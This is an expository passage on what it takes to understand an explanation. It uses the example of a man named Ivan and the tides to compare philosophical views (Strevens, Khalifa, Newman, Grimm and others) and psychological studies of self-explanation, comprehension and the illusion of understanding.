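To understand the explanation, Ivan first has to know roughly what "gravity", "causes" and "tides" mean. If his neighbour had talked about the gradient of the lunar potential, Ivan would probably have been lost.

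Ivan also needs to grasp his neighbour's claim, which takes some idea of what the world would be like if it were true. He knows that gravity pulls a dropped cup to the floor. He takes his neighbour to mean that the Moon pulls on the sea in the same way, and that without the Moon the water would rise and fall much less.

*Seeing the connection.* Ivan pictures the sea heaping up on the side of the Earth that faces the Moon. As the Earth turns, it carries his harbour through the heap, and the tide comes in. But this picture explains only one high tide a day, and his harbour has two, a little over twelve hours apart. He can't explain the second one to a friend who asks about it.

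His neighbour could. The Moon pulls the nearest water about 3.4 percent harder than it pulls the Earth's centre, and the farthest water about 3.2 percent less hard. The Earth is always falling towards the Moon as the two orbit each other. The nearest water tends to fall slightly faster than the Earth's centre and the farthest water slightly slower, so the sea tends to bulge on both sides. The harbour passes both bulges in about 24 hours and 50 minutes. Continents complicate this, and some coasts have only one high tide a day, but the two bulges explain why two is usual.

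To judge the explanation, Ivan would have to compare it with others. Galileo thought that the Earth's daily spin and its yearly journey round the Sun together made the seas slosh, like water in a barge that speeds up and slows down. His theory naturally gives one high tide a day, at about the same hour. But high tides arrive about 50 minutes later each day, as the Moon does, which is a good reason to prefer the neighbour's explanation.

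Ivan's picture also doesn't explain why the Sun has less than half the Moon's effect on the tides, even though it pulls on the Earth about 180 times as hard. This would make sense to him if he knew that the tides depend on how much the pull *varies* across the Earth, and that the Sun is so far away that its pull hardly varies. So Ivan believes a true explanation but has the wrong idea of how it works.

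The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar example from Pritchard, in which a person learns from a reliable source that the Moon's pull causes the tides. Pritchard thinks she then knows why the tides rise and fall, but he expects her to keep asking questions until she sees how the pull causes them. Ivan might not ask anything more, since his wrong picture of the connection satisfies him as well as a right one would.

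### What each view asks of the listener

No one in the debate thinks that following the words is enough. Beyond that, the main views ask for different things:

| View | What the listener must do | Does Ivan understand why there are tides? |
|---|---|---|
| Sliwa | Know the explanation, and know enough about it for the situation | Perhaps in casual conversation, but not if someone is asking about the second tide |
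| Khalifa in 2011 | Know that the explanation is the best available and say why | No |
| Khalifa in 2017 | Believe a correct explanation | Minimally, and he would understand better if he saw more connections and ruled out rivals |
| Strevens | Grasp the parts of a correct explanation and how they fit together | In part, at best |
| Newman | Make the inferences that connect the parts | Not why there are two tides a day |
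| Hills | See the connection and be able to apply it to similar cases | Probably not, since he could not explain the Sun's smaller effect |

Some of these differences come from what we take the neighbour to be explaining. Ivan has made some progress if he only wants to know why the timing of the tides follows the Moon. But if he wants to know why there are two tides a day, the neighbour's sentence answers his question only for someone who can already work out the answer.

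### Knowing by hearsay

Strevens thinks that a person can know a fact on someone else's word and have very little idea what it means, as when "H2O" is only a label to her. In *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?*, an essay for Big Questions Online, he recalls knowing as a boy that covalent bonds hold water molecules together, though "covalent" was little more to him than a glamorous technical word.

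The essay also separates understanding language from understanding the world. Most people can't read a line of ancient Greek that means "The moon has set", but they know what it is about once someone translates it. The boy had the opposite problem, because he could read the sentence about covalent bonds but was unfamiliar with its subject. In terms of the tides example, he followed the words better than he grasped the claim.

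Grasping a claim is also a matter of degree. *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* describes a woman who already knows all the dangers of smoking but quits only when she learns that a colleague has cancer. She then better appreciates what she already believed, though she has no new evidence that smoking is dangerous.

Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, offers a theory of what people like the boy are missing. He proposes that someone grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise instances of it. One of his examples is a physics student learning about a block sliding down a frictionless slope. If the block weighs 10 newtons and the slope is at 30 degrees, gravity pulls the block straight down and the slope pushes back on it with about 8.7 newtons at right angles to its surface. The two forces add up to 5 newtons down the slope, which is why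 the block slides that way.

Beginners often leave out the push a slope exerts on an object, because the slope doesn't seem to be doing anything. Suppose a student has learned by rote to draw this force and reliably gets slope problems right in exams. Strevens thinks she knows the correct explanation but doesn't fully grasp it, since she can't tell where such forces act in unfamiliar situations. When the idea clicks, she can find them almost anywhere. Memorising a definition would not have given her this ability unless she could also use it to pick out cases.

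On this theory, a person can grasp something without being able to do much with it. A child who has just learned what a prime number is can test whether 41 is prime, and so has a firm grasp of the property, though she can't prove anything interesting about primes. Strevens contrasts this with Hills's view that the ability to draw further conclusions also counts towards grasping.

Strevens does not think that grasping is a kind of knowledge. Knowledge requires a belief to be *secure*, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong, whereas grasping requires a kind of familiarity with what the belief is about. A reductionist can reply that the rote learner simply knows fewer facts about where forces act. Strevens allows that many recognitional abilities depend on knowing facts, and he thinks it unwise to insist on a sharp line between the two approaches.

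Strevens's theory only partly fits Ivan's case. Ivan recognises gravity when a cup falls, but not when the sea bulges on the far side of the Earth, so his grasp of gravity has gaps. But he struggles mainly with how the parts of the explanation fit together. Strevens concentrates on simple properties. He suggests that his theory will extend to causal relations and whole explanations, but does not work this out in detail.

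### What a conspiracy theorist can have

In his earlier paper, Strevens divides grasping into two parts. The person's mind must be in a certain state, and the world must be as she takes it to be. In his example, a demon destroys a cat at the moment you grasp that it is on the mat, but makes everything appear the same to you. You no longer grasp that the cat is on the mat, because it isn't, but your mind is in the same state as before. Strevens calls this inner state grasping*.

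An explanation can likewise meet every requirement except truth. A reader of Galileo can see how the Earth's two motions would combine to make the sea slosh. A conspiracy theorist can see how a secret plot would account for every missing document and official denial. Both can follow the words, grasp* the claims and see how they would lead to the thing explained. They may therefore understand the explanations very well without understanding why the tides rise or why the documents are missing.

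Ivan wants more than that. He wants to understand the tides themselves, so the explanation he grasps must also be correct.

As with the broken refrigerator, he can't tell by reflection alone whether the explanation is correct. He has to check it against something else, such as a tide table. People are not always good at judging explanations. Khalifa and colleagues cite experiments in which irrelevant information about the brain misled non-experts.

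### The inferences a listener has to make

Newman offers the most detailed account of what happens between hearing an explanation and understanding it. He imagines giving three audiences the same explanation of flight. The explanation is that a plane's wing is curved on top and flat underneath, so air moves faster above it than below it. The slower air underneath presses harder, and this keeps the plane up.

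A philosophy teacher tells his four-year-old daughter that a difference in pressure holds a plane up. She knows what the words mean, memorises the sentences and believes them because she trusts him. But when he asks her how a hang-glider stays up, she looks at him blankly. The students in his class have forgotten most of their physics, but they know that pressure is a force and that a force can lift things. They see why the difference in pressure holds the plane up, and that a hang-glider works in the same way, but they can't say what would happen if the wings were twice as large. Some other students, who have studied more physics, can work that out too.

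Newman concludes that the daughter knows the explanation without understanding it, and that the philosophy students understand it. He thinks Grimm and de Regt ask too much when they require the physics students' problem-solving skills, because those skills show that a person can use a theory, which goes beyond understanding one explanation.

One could object that the daughter merely knows too little, since she doesn't really know what "pressure" means. Newman answers with an example from logic. A teacher says that she does not own both a cat and a lizard. It follows that she has no cat or she has no lizard, and so that if she has a cat, she has no lizard. Newman says that students can know what each line means, and accept that each follows from the one before, and still not see how. When he marks their exams, he finds that knowing the first line "really well" does not reveal the last one.

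He then describes how people make the connections. He treats a person's beliefs as a set of "if-then" rules, and says that two rules are *coupled* when one sets off the other. Applied to the tides, the rules might be:

- If the Moon pulls the near side of the Earth harder than the far side, it stretches the Earth's water along the line between them.
- If it stretches the water that way, the sea bulges on both sides.
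- If the sea bulges on both sides, a harbour usually passes two bulges as the Earth turns.

Someone who has merely memorised these rules knows the explanation. On Newman's account, she understands it when the first rule leads her to the second, and the second to the third. People learn to make such connections by generalising from examples and then allowing for exceptions, as when a child learns that birds fly and later that penguins don't. Ivan has coupled the wrong rules, because he goes from "the Moon pulls the water" to "the water moves towards the Moon" and stops there.

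Newman adds in *An Evidentialist Account of Explanatory Understanding* that a listener must supply the right kind of link. English has many words for how one thing produces another, such as "caused", "allowed" and "forced", and an explanation often leaves the listener to work out which applies. His example is the muon, a particle that lasts about 2.2 microseconds but survives a journey of 333 microseconds from the upper atmosphere to the ground. The explanation is that it travels at 99.9978 percent of the speed of light, and at this speed, according to Einstein's theory of relativity, its time passes about 150 times more slowly than ours.

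Newman describes a student, Bill, who knows the definitions of all the terms in this explanation and can do the arithmetic. But he has never considered how one observer's measurements compare with another's, and he could mistakenly think that Earth's clocks cause clocks on the muon to run slow. He has what Newman calls linguistic understanding of the explanation, but he can't see how it removes the puzzle.

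Newman also argues that a listener can understand an explanation without judging it against its rivals. One explanation of why the *Titanic* sank is that it hit an iceberg, the heads of its rivets popped off, and water flooded six compartments when the ship could survive the flooding of only four. A listener can understand this without considering whether the captain was going too fast or whether the lookouts should have had binoculars. Newman adds that requiring a comparison would be circular, because nobody can compare explanations properly without already understanding them.

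The circularity objection works against anyone who thinks that people come to understand an explanation *by* comparing it with others. It does not refute Khalifa's later view, which requires no comparison for minimal understanding. Given Strevens's distinction, someone can also first grasp* several possible explanations, compare them, and then come to understand the event through the correct one.

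Newman's example of flight shows why judging an explanation matters. Many planes have wings with the same curve above and below, and stunt planes can fly upside down, so the shape he describes can't be what keeps planes up in general. The angle at which a wing meets the air matters a great deal. His philosophy students understood the explanation without noticing this problem, so they understood flight less well than they thought.

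Newman argues that inferring is something people do, so making these inferences is a kind of knowing how, which does not reduce to knowing facts. But people also have to do things to gain ordinary knowledge, as Emily Sullivan pointed out about telling the colour of a traffic light. Newman's examples do support Grimm's point about the pupil who accepted every statement in the proof without seeing the connection.

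### Can a speaker pass on understanding by telling?

If the listener has to make the connections, it is natural to doubt that a speaker can simply pass on her understanding. In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett calls people who think she can't "pessimists" and people who think she can "optimists".

Burnyeat, whose work on Plato helped revive interest in understanding, was pessimistic about whether one person can give it to another. In a passage that Grimm (2019) quotes in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, Burnyeat says that every schoolboy can know on a teacher's word that some statements prove a theorem, but that seeing how they prove it is quite different: "That is something one can only do for oneself." Zagzebski agrees, and thinks a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions in which students may come to understand.

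Hills gives another reason for doubt. She thinks that understanding involves abilities, and that hardly anyone learns to swim or ride a bicycle by reading a textbook. An expert's advice can help, but usually only together with practice.

Grimm replies that philosophers have chosen only hard examples, such as quantum mechanics. He was once waiting for a train to King's Cross when a voice announced that a passenger's illness had delayed it. He thinks that everyone on the platform immediately understood why the train was late. The same thing happens when a friend arrives late and explains, "Traffic." If someone asks why a dish is so spicy, it is enough to say that the cook put in jalapeños.

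These listeners learn only a little, but Grimm thinks they gain understanding. The passengers can now rule out a strike, a terrorist attack and faulty equipment. They understand easily because they already know a lot about trains and illness and can connect the new fact to that knowledge. Someone who had never heard of cars would learn nothing useful from "Traffic".

Boyd (2017) similarly concludes in *Testifying Understanding* that some understanding is easy for almost everyone, and some is easy only for a person with the right background. Suppose you are watching baseball with a friend who knows the game well. The pitcher deliberately throws four bad pitches, which gives the batter a free walk to first base. Your friend explains that the pitcher's team needs one more out to end the inning, and that this batter is very good and might have let a runner score, while the next one is weak. If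 you know the basic rules, you understand at once. Similarly, a pitcher who can already throw a curveball may learn from a few words how to throw a slider, but a beginner would not.

Boyd accepts that nobody can hand over the act of grasping itself. But he says that in easy cases, taking in what the speaker says is enough to make the listener grasp the connection. So he and Burnyeat may agree about what happens in the listener's mind but disagree about whether to call it passing on understanding.

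Grimm also argues that a listener has to do some work to gain *knowledge* from what she is told. In his comparison, philosophers tend to assume that passing on knowledge is like handing someone a corkscrew, while passing on understanding is like handing her its parts in a box. But a person who is told that phonemes can take variant allophones learns nothing if she does not know the words. And if a host says "There isn't any food, let's order a pizza", his guest has to work out that he means food in the house, and perhaps only food he is willing to share. Grimm concludes that how well telling passes on either knowledge or understanding depends on how ready the listener is.

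He is right that being told something is never entirely passive, but the listener's work differs in the two cases. To gain knowledge from the remark about food, the guest has to work out what the host is claiming. Ivan already knows what the remark about the Moon claims, but he still has to see how the claim accounts for a second tide. In cases like "Traffic" the listener does both kinds of work at once, which is why they look alike. In cases like the tides, the listener can work out the claim without seeing how it explains anything, and this is the difference Burnyeat had in mind. It may not separate understanding from knowledge, though, because Grimm thinks that seeing a connection is also a way of knowing it.

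According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hazlett observes that nobody can *believe* something for another person either, yet we don't conclude that knowledge can't be passed on. This is a good answer to the argument that understanding must be first-hand, but it doesn't make an explanation any easier for the listener to understand. If the neighbour also told Ivan that scientists have rejected Galileo's theory, he would know that her explanation is better without being able to say why.

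### When people overrate their understanding

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) tested how well people can explain what they think they understand. They asked 16 graduate students to rate their understanding of 48 items, including zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, from 1 to 7. The students' ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four devices worked, then rose again after they read an expert's explanation.

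In further experiments, people overrated themselves less when asked about capital cities, the plots of films or procedures such as baking biscuits. This makes sense if understanding a device means knowing how its parts affect one another. Someone who tries to recall the capital of Brazil finds out immediately whether she can. But someone who can picture a zip and knows that the slider joins the teeth may not notice that she doesn't know how until she tries to explain it. Ivan could discover the gap in his understanding of the tides in the same way.

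Later researchers have confirmed the fall in ratings, but not all the findings built on it. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people who tried to explain how a political policy would work became less sure that they understood it and more moderate in their opinions. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the experiments with more than a thousand participants in total. People again reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their opinions did not become more moderate.

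### Learning by explaining to oneself

Explaining also helps people make connections. Michelene Chi and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting self-explanations improves understanding*, gave 24 eighth-graders a text about blood circulation. Fourteen had to explain each line to themselves after reading it, and the other ten read the whole text twice. Between a test before the reading and one after, the first group's scores improved by 32 percentage points and the second group's by 22.

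Of the students who explained the text to themselves, those who did so most often all ended up with a correct picture of how the blood circulates, while many of the others did not. They also did better on hard questions, including ones about what a part of the system does, which the text only implied. This supports Newman's claim that a person has to add inferences to what she hears, though the students who explained most may also have been the most able or motivated. The benefit seems to be real, since Kiran Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 results from 64 research reports and found that prompting learners to explain improved their learning by about half a standard deviation on average.

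Explaining can also mislead people. Khalifa and colleagues report that prompting people to explain new information usually helps them find useful patterns in it, but that when it has no real patterns, people who try to explain it may sort things wrongly and make worse predictions. They may find connections that aren't there, as Ivan would if he used the Moon to explain why his harbour is busier on Tuesdays.

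### Remembering a text and modelling what it describes

The psychologist Walter Kintsch distinguished several things a reader can keep from a text. She may remember its exact words or the statements it makes, which he called the *textbase*. She may also build a *situation model*, a mental picture of what the text describes that draws on what she already knows. In one of his examples, a text says that a baby has a hole in the wall between two parts of its heart, so its blood can't get rid of enough carbon dioxide and the baby looks purple. A reader can reproduce this sentence from the textbase. To work out how the hole makes the baby look purple, she has to know that blood passes through the lungs and leaves them a brighter red.

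Kintsch and colleagues (1990) had people read short stories, then tested whether they recognized particular sentences from them immediately, after 40 minutes, after two days and after four days. Memory for the exact wording vanished quickly and memory for the statements faded over the four days, but memory for the situation stayed about as good. Connected knowledge therefore seems to last longer than knowledge of separate statements. The situation model could still be a kind of knowledge, though, since a reader's picture of the baby's heart could consist of things that she knows.

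Kintsch, Danielle McNamara and colleagues (1996) also found that the benefit of a clearer text depends on what the reader already knows. They gave schoolchildren versions of a text about heart disease that either spelled out the connections or left gaps. Children who knew little about the heart learned more from the clearer versions, but those who already knew a good deal did better on questions that required inference and problem-solving after reading a version with gaps, perhaps because they had to make the connections themselves. In 2007 Tenaha O'Reilly and McNamara found that the gaps mainly helped knowledgeable readers who were less skilled at reading. Skilled readers with good background knowledge could also benefit from the clearer text.

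This fits what Grimm and Boyd say about telling. How much listeners understand from an explanation depends on what they bring to it, so the neighbour's choice of words can't make her sentence about the Moon good or bad for everyone.

### Students' "knowledge objects"

In *Knowledge objects*, Noel Entwistle and Ference Marton (1994) analysed interviews with university students who had been revising for their final exams. Some students described what they had learned as a tightly connected whole that they could almost see. They did not have every detail in mind, but felt that the details would come when they needed them. Entwistle and Marton called these wholes "knowledge objects". In an exam, a student could use one to decide what to say next and to adapt an explanation to the question.

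Other students relied more on the structure of their lecture notes. They might picture a page and reproduce it, and they could struggle if the question called for a different arrangement. This is close to the difference between being able to follow one explanation and being able to construct another from the same material. The evidence comes from a few students describing their own experience, and Rozenblit and Keil's results give us reason to be careful with such descriptions. A student who sees her subject as a whole may still find, when she has to explain it, that some parts do not connect.
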